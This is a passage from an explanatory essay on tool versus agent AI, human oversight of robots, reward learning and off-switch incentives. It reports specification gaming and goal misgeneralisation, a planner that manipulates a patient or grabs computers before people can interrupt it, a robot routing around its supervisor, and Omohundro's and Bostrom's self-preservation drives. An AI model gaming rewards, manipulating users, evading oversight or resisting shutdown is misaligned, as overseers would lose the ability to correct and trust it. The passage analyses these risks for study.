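Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, thought the danger begins before the last step. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) accepted that a planner that only advises might turn out to be the right design, but denied that limiting it to advice would make it easy to build safely.

A program with many possible actions cannot try every plan, as Shakey's builders had recognised. Yudkowsky pointed out that a route planner would use a search method such as A*, which extends the most promising partial routes first, or a faster version that accepts any route within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the program may return one that takes 60. Which route it returns depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the score. This hardly matters on a map, where every candidate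 is a route along roads. A search for ways to cure a disease or win an election is not limited in this way, and its shortcuts may introduce features into the plan that the person who wrote the score did not choose.

People may also be unable to check the result. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky argued that if a planner recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. The example is somewhat weaker now, because other programs can predict the folding of many proteins, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. But people who rely on a second program have to trust that program instead, and nobody can run a harmless trial of a plan for a whole economy.

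Designers might then require plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky argued that the program would have to predict how readers would react to each explanation and choose among explanations on that basis. He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only displays an answer, which is that death is near and certain, but the despairing patient commits suicide and the disease is gone at no cost.

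Karnofsky replied in the comments that the display could be a fixed routine with no objective of its own. His test case was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A programmer could write an approximation of AIXI that computes its best policy, prints it and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for carrying it out. People would read the policy, adjust the objective and repeat until the results looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its own sensor readings by combining an enormous number of programs, and none of them has to describe the world in terms that people recognise, so people reading the printed policy would not know what it was about.

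Much depends on whether a simple routine can translate the machine's answer. This works for a route because the driver and the program both use roads to describe it. It would also have worked for Shakey, whose world model consisted of statements such as INROOM(BOX1,R2). A learned model with billions of numbers contains nothing so easy to print. Bur's example is a weaker objection than the translation problem, since the program goes wrong only if it factors in the effect of its own report when choosing what to report. Several people in the discussion thread thought a designer would have to build that in deliberately, though others doubted it.

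Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. He noted that a computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car applies stability control without suggesting it to the driver, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of telling workers how to move through blinking lights on a bracelet.

### Bostrom: four kinds that can imitate one another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the choice. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide from the same year, he distinguished an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next (as the crate robot does on a small scale), and a sovereign, which acts by itself to pursue possibly long-range objectives. He treated tools separately, as software that does not behave like an agent.

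Bostrom argued that each kind could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle becomes a genie if somebody asks it every second which way a motor should turn and connects its answers to the motor. A genie serves as an oracle if it is ordered to write down an answer and do nothing else. Which kind is safest is therefore less obvious than their names imply. Even an oracle that works perfectly gives enormous power to whoever asks the questions, and a genie is no safer than the person who commands it.

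A genie might describe its plan before acting, which resembles Karnofsky's display. According to the reading guide, this preview helps only when the machine can tell that an effect might matter but not how much. If the machine can predict that people would hate an effect, it can avoid it without asking. If it has no record that the effect matters, it will probably leave it out of the summary. For example, the crate robot could show its route as a line on the floor plan and still leave out the fire door.

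Bostrom takes the objection to tools further in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A program sophisticated enough to plan its own search for a solution might find that the search would go better with more computers and without people who could interrupt it, and might act on this before displaying anything. More computing power would then be an instrumental goal, like Shakey's trip to the next room. Bostrom concludes that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria govern it. The scenario requires a program that can obtain computers or affect people while it searches. A route planner with fixed memory cannot do this, but a system that manages its own computing might.

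### Gwern: why people would choose agents

Gwern, an independent writer, argued that people would give up tool AI even if it were safer. A person who approves every action slows the process down. If a person's check takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, and the software becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people take up half of the time a process needs (*h* = ½), software that is ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in the software can more than double its speed. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers. Gwern applied it to high-frequency share trading, where no firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable.

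Human involvement may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, less skilled players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

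Gwern's less familiar argument is that acting improves learning. Suppose a robot arm must make six movements to grip an object, choosing each correctly from ten options. A random sequence succeeds once in a million attempts, so even a large collection of random recordings may not contain one successful grip to learn from. An arm that can test one movement at a time, and gets a signal when it is right, needs at most 60 attempts. Without signals along the way, trying things out helps much less, as Gwern acknowledged. In a better-known case, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

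Gwern offered a short proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match any tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools, because an agent's additional options include harmful ones.

Gwern did not see even Google Maps as a clear case of a tool, and called it a "secret agent". Its owner presumably tests changes on users and keeps those that increase use, while drivers who follow its directions alter the traffic that it measures. The label "secret agent" fits the company, the software and the drivers together better than it fits the program that draws the route, but the example shows why removing the last step from the code may not remove the influence.

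### Drexler: services that finish

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler accepted that people would want powerful automation but denied that this requires one powerful agent. He described a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. His model is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished. It might translate better if it knew more psychology or chemistry, but that knowledge would not give it a reason to stay switched on or acquire property.

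Bostrom had thought it infeasible to write special software for every task in a modern economy. Drexler answered that developing new software can itself be a service. Together, the services could then cover as many tasks as a general agent, without any part of the collection having a lasting goal for the whole. Some services would be agents, but with limited jobs.

This also weakens Gwern's argument about learning. An arm may have to practise gripping to learn it, but Drexler separates the system that learns from the product people use, so the arm in the warehouse need not experiment on customers' crates. Similarly, a central development process can learn from the combined experience of many self-driving cars while each car's program stays fixed until the next update.

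Drexler also had a partial answer to the problem of manipulative advice. If designers score an adviser by how well things turn out, it can raise its score by steering the client's decision. Scoring its forecasts of what would happen if the client chose each option removes that incentive. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons, and that a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent under conditions nobody had yet worked out.

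He expected competition to push people to hand over tactical decisions more than strategic ones. Tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields benefit from fast reactions, while strategic decisions carry higher stakes and allow more time.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, revived the case for systems that do not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions. One part generates theories of how the world works, and another uses them to calculate the probability that an answer is true. They suggested it could help scientists, help build safer AI, and serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

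The calculation takes several theories into account. Suppose the crate robot's plan is to push crate 4 aside. On one theory, with a probability of 70%, the crate is heavy and there is a 1% chance that it ends up against the fire door. On the other, with a probability of 30%, it slides easily and the chance is 80%. The combined risk is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.247,

or about 25%. A guardrail that allowed risks of up to 5% would pass the plan if it considered only the more probable theory, and block it once it counted both.

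Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its affordances (the range of things it can do). A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Designers can therefore make an agent less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or shortening the period over which it can plan. Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets minimum requirements that a system must meet before its agency is graded. It must measurably change its surroundings, pursue a goal in several steps, and keep track of the state of things. A route planner that only displays routes fails this test, whereas on Bengio's scale it has few affordances.

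The graded account is more useful here because affordances are easy to add. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, doing it, and reporting what happened. This takes little more than a loop in a short program. They rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent it, much as Karnofsky relied on security in 2012.

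To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, they propose asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive in Bur's example, but an election forecast made as if the forecast did not exist may be wrong once voters read it. The safety guarantees hold only as computing power grows towards the point where the system finds the exact probabilities, whereas a real guardrail would have to work with approximations. The researchers themselves say that competing companies and countries tend to favour systems with more agency. They hope that a safe alternative would make it easier to agree on rules, but the design does not ensure such agreement.

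### How far agents have replaced advisers

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked how the forecasts of 2012 had turned out. The best-known AI systems then were language models that answered in text and left the user to act, which looked quite like Karnofsky's default. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as focusing on general agents, and such agents are in ordinary use in 2026. The change did not require a new kind of calculation, because a model that can write advice can also write commands for other software to run.

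People still use AI systems as advisers where they have time to review the advice and a mistake would be serious. Engineers could check Perseverance's routes before a drive because nothing forced the rover to set off immediately. Drexler expected roughly this, but tactical decisions do not always have smaller stakes than strategic ones. Gwern reports that by 2019 American military papers had moved from promising that a human would decide on every use of force towards weapons whose choices people could audit afterwards.

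### A body that cannot wait

Balance gives a robot very little time. Treat a two-legged robot as a weight on a stick, at a height *h* above the floor. If it starts to lean and nothing corrects it, then for small angles the lean after *t* seconds is

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)),

where *θ*₀ is the first lean, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With *h* at one metre, a lean of 1 degree becomes 2.5 degrees after half a second and more than 11 after a full second. Someone who needed two seconds to approve each correction would be approving it for a robot on the floor.

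The crate robot has wheels and won't fall over, but approving its every correction would still take far too long. If it drives 12 metres at 1.5 metres per second and corrects its wheels 100 times a second, it makes 800 corrections in 8 seconds. At two seconds per approval, a person would need almost 27 minutes to approve them all. Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can criticise them therefore applies even to these wheel corrections.

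A person can still approve other things.

| What the person approves | In the warehouse | How often | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | Crate 7 at dock B | Once for each job | The route and everything the robot does on the way |
| The plan | A route on the floor plan, with every crate that the robot will push | Before it sets out, and whenever the plan changes | The exact movements, and any effect missing from the preview |
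| The limits | At most 1.5 metres per second; touch no crate except 7; stay two metres from the fire door | Once for many jobs | Anything within the limits |
| Each motion | One correction to the wheels | 100 times a second | Nothing, but no person can keep up |

Approving plans is practical for a few robots but becomes a burden with many. Suppose each robot replans three times an hour and a person takes 30 seconds to check a plan. Twenty robots then need 30 minutes of checking an hour, which one person can manage. Fifty robots need 75 minutes. The owner can hire a second person, check less carefully or approve only limits, and the last two cost less. Limits work at any speed because software on the robot enforces them, but someone has to anticipate problems like the fire door.

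Gwern's argument about speed and Yudkowsky's remark about factory robots hold for a robot's individual motions. The robot can't show each motion to a person and wait for approval, and a self-driving car that asked before each touch of the brake would be useless. Karnofsky's proposal can still work for the robot's planner, which can show its route and wait, just as the ground team for Deep Space 1 could send a finished plan instead of goals. Drexler's division between tactical and strategic control also fits a robot well, since controlling the wheels is tactical and choosing jobs is strategic.

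Having a body makes no difference to Yudkowsky's main argument. The danger he described comes from a wide search whose results people cannot check, and a planner with no moving parts could run one. The crate robot reacts far faster than a person, but if its planner can only choose between aisles, its plans pose little danger. Speed also does not determine whether agents learn better than tools, since a robot can practice before delivery.

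For Scientist AI, a robot raises a problem of arithmetic as well as speed. Suppose a guardrail could check all 800 corrections in time, and passed each one that carried a risk of harm of no more than 1 in 10,000. If every correction came right up to that limit and the risks were independent, the chance of harm on the trip would be

1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or nearly 8%. To keep the whole trip to 1 in 10,000, the guardrail would have to estimate the risk of each correction to about one part in eight million, or else judge the trip as a whole. Judging the trip as a whole means checking the plan, and for a single robot a person has time to do that too.

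## 2016–2026: robots trained by reward and directed in words

A person can approve a robot's plan only if the plan exists in a form that people can read. Over the past decade engineers have increasingly trained robots instead of writing their rules, and a trained robot may contain neither a readable plan nor a readable objective. Its behaviour comes from a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little to improve the outputs.

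### Reward, return and the learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The return is the total reward from one attempt. Many designs make later rewards count for less, by multiplying them by a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the return is

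*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … = Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ.

Suppose the crate robot earns 10 points when crate 7 reaches dock B and nothing otherwise, with *γ* = 0.9. A delivery at step 5 gives a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A delivery at step 10 gives about 3.5. Training for the highest return will therefore favour short routes, even though the reward is 10 points however long the delivery takes.

Training produces a learned policy, which takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs an action. The training procedure uses the returns to make successful actions more likely. The finished policy needs only the sensor readings, so the finished robot may hold no copy of the reward. The calculation that converts a picture of the aisle into a turn of the wheels doesn't use the 10 points, and an engineer could delete the program that awarded them without changing how the robot drives.

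The same is true of some of the most capable robots now at work. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained a model called π∗0.6 to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) set the reward at −1 for every step before the last, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt and a large penalty for the last step of a failed one. People decided which attempts had succeeded. The researchers did not discount later rewards, so the return from a success was minus the number of steps it took.

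A separate network, the value function, learned to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. The team used it to grade recorded actions. The advantage of an action compares what happened with what the value function had predicted:

advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before.

If the value function predicts 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25 more, the robot has saved five steps, so the advantage is 40 − 10 − 25 = 5. If the second prediction is 35 instead, the advantage is −5.

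The team then trained the policy on all the recordings, good and bad. They labelled actions whose advantage was above a threshold with the words "Advantage: positive" and the rest with "Advantage: negative". They always labelled corrections by human operators as positive. When the robot works, its software supplies the words "Advantage: positive", and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with those words in training. The policy does not use the value function or add up rewards. On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The shop robot in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) learned in much the same way.

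A reward can also affect a model that was not trained with it. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained the company's next model to imitate recordings, including some that π∗0.6 had produced during its training by reward. The new model matched π∗0.6 at folding, building boxes and making espresso, although its training used labels for speed, quality and mistakes instead of a reward.

### Intended, specified and pursued

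Engineers using a planner can compare the objective they want with the one they typed, but a learned policy adds a third. The intended objective is what people want, the specified objective is what the reward measures, and the pursued objective is the result that the policy's behaviour keeps leading to when circumstances change. For example, people may intend the crate robot to take crate 7 to dock B without blocking a fire door. The reward may count only a label scanned at dock B, and the policy may have learned to carry crates north because dock B was at the north end of every practice hall.

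A simulated robot hand is the standard example of a gap between the objective people intend and the one they specify. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and a program learned a reward that agreed with their choices. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people had intended a grasp, but their choices specified something that looked like one from a single angle. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

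Wiener's bottle factory has the same fault. Researchers now call it specification gaming, which means that a machine scores well in a way nobody wanted. Robots that learn from human labels can still do this. Amin and colleagues tested whether training could remove one bad habit, folding T-shirts with the collar face down, by counting a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. The training could remove the habit only because someone had noticed it and included the collar's position in the definition of success.

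The policy can also go wrong when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still skilfully avoiding monsters and pits. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

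A character that runs through a level will bump into some coins by accident. To measure how often, *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, with a baseline agent. The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The reward itself could not have prevented this. If the coin is always at the end, running to the coin and running to the end earn the same points on every level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. Some arithmetic suggests how slight the difference was. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55% of the time, it loses 10 points on 45% of those levels, or

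0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points

per level on average, which is less than 1% of the reward available. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), got a similar improvement by scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level. The agent then found coins anywhere. For the crate robot, moving dock B in a few of the practice halls would probably break the link with north, but the engineers would have to suspect that link, and there may be others.

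"Running to the end" is itself a guess about what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet its value function, the part meant to estimate future reward, gave the highest scores to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those scores. So the value function had not learned about the coin either, and its scores did not match how the agent moved.

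In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was good play. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the learned policy, unlike Shakey's software, had no record of what each step was for.

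Sometimes people have not decided exactly what they want. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether its trainers cared about colour or shape, and they had not needed to decide this during training.

The hand gamed its specification, and the runner learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that a machine with the first fault scores highly on the reward, while one with the second scores poorly once conditions change. An engineer who keeps measuring the reward after delivery would therefore detect the runner's fault but not the hand's.

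### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

An instruction in words seems to put the objective back inside the robot, where a person can read and change it. Shakey accepted typed English in 1971, but only sentences that a small program could turn into logic. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can handle much looser requests. In 2022, however, they had no information about the room or the robot, so a model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot didn't have one.

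SayCan, which Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google published that year in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, scored every skill on the robot's list by multiplying two numbers, then chose the skill with the highest score. The first number came from a language model and measured how likely the skill's description was as the next step in carrying out the request. The second came from a value function, which used the current camera image to estimate the robot's chance of succeeding at that skill. Here is an example for the spilled drink, with invented numbers.

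| Possible next step | Language model's rating | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a vacuum cleaner | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Go to the table | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The robot would have chosen the vacuum cleaner if it had used only the language model, or gone to the table if it had used only the value function. Multiplying the two numbers effectively rules out useless or impossible steps, because their product is near zero. Once the robot has found the sponge, the software adds that step to the text and recalculates the products. Picking up the sponge may now have a rating of 0.70 and a chance of 0.85, because the sponge is in view.

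SayCan stored the objective as the original sentence, followed by a list of the steps so far. The robot chose the order of the steps, but people had supplied the skills. Before every step, it used value functions learned through reinforcement learning, which shows that a working robot can still use what reward training produced. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a suitable sequence 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time.

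SayCan picks steps that people tend to include when they describe similar jobs, so it can handle a request that nobody could write as a formula. Unlike Shakey's planner, it does not prove that its steps will reach the goal. Neither the language model's rating nor the estimated chance of success directly measures side effects. A robot that was good at pushing crates would get a high chance of success for shoving crate 4 against the fire door, and only the language model's rating could count against that step.

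### From pictures and words to movement

SayCan's language model could choose a skill but had no influence on how the arm moved. A vision-language-action model also controls the movement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes robot commands as a special kind of language, which such a model learns along with images and ordinary text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, camera images and numerical joint readings from the robot as inputs, and numerical actions as outputs. Engineers usually start with a network that already links pictures with words, then train it on recordings of robots, most of them made while a person operated the arms.

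Many robots divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress, and an action model that turns each step into movement. Google's earlier technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), describes the same pairing. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which presents a set of simulated household tasks, calls the slow and fast halves of another model, GR00T N1.5, "system 2" and "system 1", but there the slow half interprets the scene for the fast half rather than giving it a list of steps. A large model may take more than a second to produce a useful answer, which is too slow to direct each movement, just as human approval would be.

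### "Peel vegetables"

π0.7 is a good system to follow through in detail, because Ai and colleagues give the timing of nearly every part. It has about five billion adjustable numbers, of which 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. One of their example prompts begins with the task "peel vegetables".

The sentence goes first to a high-level policy, a network of the same design that has learned to write the next step in words. It receives the task, the camera images and the steps so far, and here it produces "pick up the peeler". This step, which nobody typed, is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, but no programmer wrote a rule connecting it with peeling.

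An instruction such as "pick up the peeler" leaves out details like where on the handle the gripper should close. An optional second network therefore uses the instruction and the current camera views to generate pictures of what the cameras should show in the near future, with the peeler in the gripper. This takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful processors, and the robot keeps using its earlier pictures in the meantime. The software starts generating new pictures whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

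The action model then receives the task, the current step, the pictures, the positions of the joints, a few labels, and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames from the past few seconds. The labels in this example are "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." Speed is measured in time steps, and at 50 a second, 8,000 of them last 160 seconds. In training, the labels showed how long each recorded attempt took, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether it contained a mistake at that moment. When the robot is working, the software always fills in the best quality and no mistakes, and it sets the speed to match the faster recordings.

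The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a "chunk" of 50 commands, which covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. If somebody moves the peeler at the worst moment, the robot keeps moving towards its old position for half a second, plus up to 0.13 seconds of computing time.

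At the bottom, a simple controller drives each joint towards its commanded position. Controllers of this type apply an effort of

*u* = *K*ₚ(*q*∗ − *q*) − *K*_d *v*,

where *q*∗ is the commanded position, *q* is the actual one, *v* is the joint's speed, and the two constants set how hard the joint pushes and how strongly it brakes. Devol's arm worked in a similar way, but its stored positions lasted until somebody taught it again, and these last for half a second.

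| Stage | What it holds of the objective | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | What he or she really wants | The sentence "peel vegetables" |
| High-level policy | The sentence and the steps so far | The next step, "pick up the peeler" |
| Picture generator | The step in words | How the scene should look within a few seconds |
| Action model | The task, the step, the pictures and the labels | The next second of joint positions |
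| Controller | One position for each joint | How hard each motor pushes |

The pictures fit the definition of a stored objective well, because they describe a result and leave the movements open. The action model sometimes produces movements that were not in its training. People had taught a small two-armed robot to fold shirts with its grippers tilted. On a larger, heavier robot that had no folding recordings, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms.

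The high-level policy has learned to judge from images whether the peeler is firmly in the gripper and whether it is time to pick up a carrot. No program in this chain checks for success by comparing the room with a formula, as Shakey's did. An engineer can read the step the policy writes but not the reasons for it.

### When the words have no effect

A robot can store an instruction and still ignore it. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene during training, the model can learn to copy that behaviour and ignore the words. This is the same problem as in CoinRun. For example, if dirty dishes on a table always go into the dish bin, the image of the dishes predicts the robot's movement as well as the instruction does, so training does not force the model to use the instruction.

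The researchers tested for this by reversing familiar jobs. In all their recordings of clearing a table, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub, so they told the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the recordings they had collected only showed food going from fridge to microwave. Earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, but it needed the generated pictures for the fridge task. The pictures probably helped because the network that draws them had learned from a far wider range of images than any robot had recorded.

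These tests matter for control because an owner who types a new objective wants the robot's behaviour to change, and seeing the new sentence on a screen does not establish that it will. Shakey's planner worked only from the typed goal, so the link between goal and behaviour was certain. With a learned policy, the behaviour may depend on the instruction to a greater or lesser degree, which can be measured by giving instructions that go against the robot's habits.

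### How often they succeed

Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training recordings, and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. On the shirt-folding test with the larger robot, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The researchers admit that it is hard to establish whether a task is unfamiliar, because such a large collection of recordings may contain related skills under another label.

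Long tasks are harder because errors add up. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and the robot never retries, it completes the job only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With one retry per step, the success rate rises to 99% for each step and about 90% for the job. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the robot can detect that a step has failed. Parada reports that Google's reasoning model now keeps track of jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can correct itself after a failed step. Physical Intelligence has added a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

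π0.7 failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job absent from its robot recordings. A person had to talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained the high-level policy on those spoken steps, and the robot did about as well by itself, without anyone having to steer its arms. In an interview carried in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, one researcher recalled that the success rate in an early air-fryer trial rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour spent improving the explanation.

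So people no longer supply the movements for a new job, but they may still supply the plan. They also provide the recordings (tens of thousands of hours for π∗0.6), judge whether the robot succeeded, and correct it. Adapting a model to a new robot body takes less work than it did. Parada says Google's smaller action model adapts with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. According to its model card, it then succeeded 53.3% of the time on one new robot and 75.6% on another. It remains limited on tasks unlike those in its training.

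General language models have recently overtaken these specialised systems on some tests. They control a robot by writing and running code, without a network made for movement. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above every dedicated robot model. On the hardest tasks of one test with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Those figures seem to include the failures, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12.

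| Test, November 2026 | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Playground's hardest tasks | Real robots | One in ten completed by the best language model |
| Ember-0 | Real two-armed robot, 16 tasks, 30 runs each | 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra; 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid, 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 61 of 100 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra; 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

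The Ember-0 results come from a Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The model managed to spread out a T-shirt, a task at which all 143 earlier attempts by AI systems had failed. Averages don't show how much performance varies between skills. In the humanoid test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every model could walk to a target without disturbing a package. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 runs, and none had any laundry in the washing machine at the end. Workplaces are harder still. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that both leading models scored zero for handling objects in a new test based on real jobs, such as making milk tea and working a till.

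A language model can also help write a robot's program before the robot moves. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a two-armed robot that ran programs developed with a language model. The model took no part in the trials, and the programs succeeded 92.1% of the time on eight tasks. This is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, since the model's work is finished before the robot acts and people can inspect the code first. Like the robot programs of 1983, however, such code can handle only the situations it was written to handle.

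Where the model does stay in control, its makers have begun to test whether it refers difficult decisions to people. Google's newest safety test checks whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask for help when it is uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear.

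## 2016–2026: switching off a machine that has an objective

In Google's humanoid, the model that directs the work also decides when to stop. This is safe only while the model's decisions match what people want. Wiener feared that people would stop a machine too late. Since 2016, researchers have calculated when a machine would score better on its own objective if nobody could stop it, and have tested whether existing AI systems let people switch them off.

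### How an objective becomes a reason to stay on

A taught arm's program cannot favour actions that would stop somebody from cutting its power halfway to dock B, because it only lists positions and never compares a future in which the arm keeps running with one in which it does not. A planner compares possible futures whenever it chooses between plans.

Suppose the crate robot's planner picks whichever plan has the best chance of getting crate 7 to dock B. The short route passes the supervisor's desk, and she stops the robot there on one trip in five. When she doesn't, it arrives 95% of the time, so the chance of delivery is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A longer route through a back aisle, where she can't see the robot, succeeds 90% of the time. Because a stop counts as a failed delivery, the planner will choose the back aisle. Nobody programmed the robot to avoid the supervisor, and it doesn't need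 to fear the off switch to do so.

This happens only if the world model includes the supervisor's stops and the robot can do something to make them less likely. Shakey's model described rooms, doors and boxes but no off switch, so its planner could not have found such a plan. The drawbacks of avoiding a stop also affect the choice, so the robot would go past the desk if the back aisle worked only 70% of the time.

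An engineer might try counting a stop as a success. The short route then scores 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, and the planner takes it. But a stop now scores 1 while an ordinary trip scores 0.95, so the planner would favour any route on which the supervisor was certain to stop it. Scoring a stop at 0.95 removes the incentives both to avoid stops and to seek them, because the trip then scores 0.95 however often she intervenes. But the planner then also has no reason to keep the stop button working.

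The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the example of a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, he argued, so preventing people from unplugging it becomes an instrumental goal. He was responding to roboticists, who often answer worries about safety with "We can always unplug it!" The robot would also resist any attempt to make it play checkers, since that would leave less time for chess.

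*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual form. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, whether or not it values survival itself. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, without feeling any urge to do so. He also noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. Similarly, a crate robot would lose nothing by stopping if another robot were certain to deliver crate 7.

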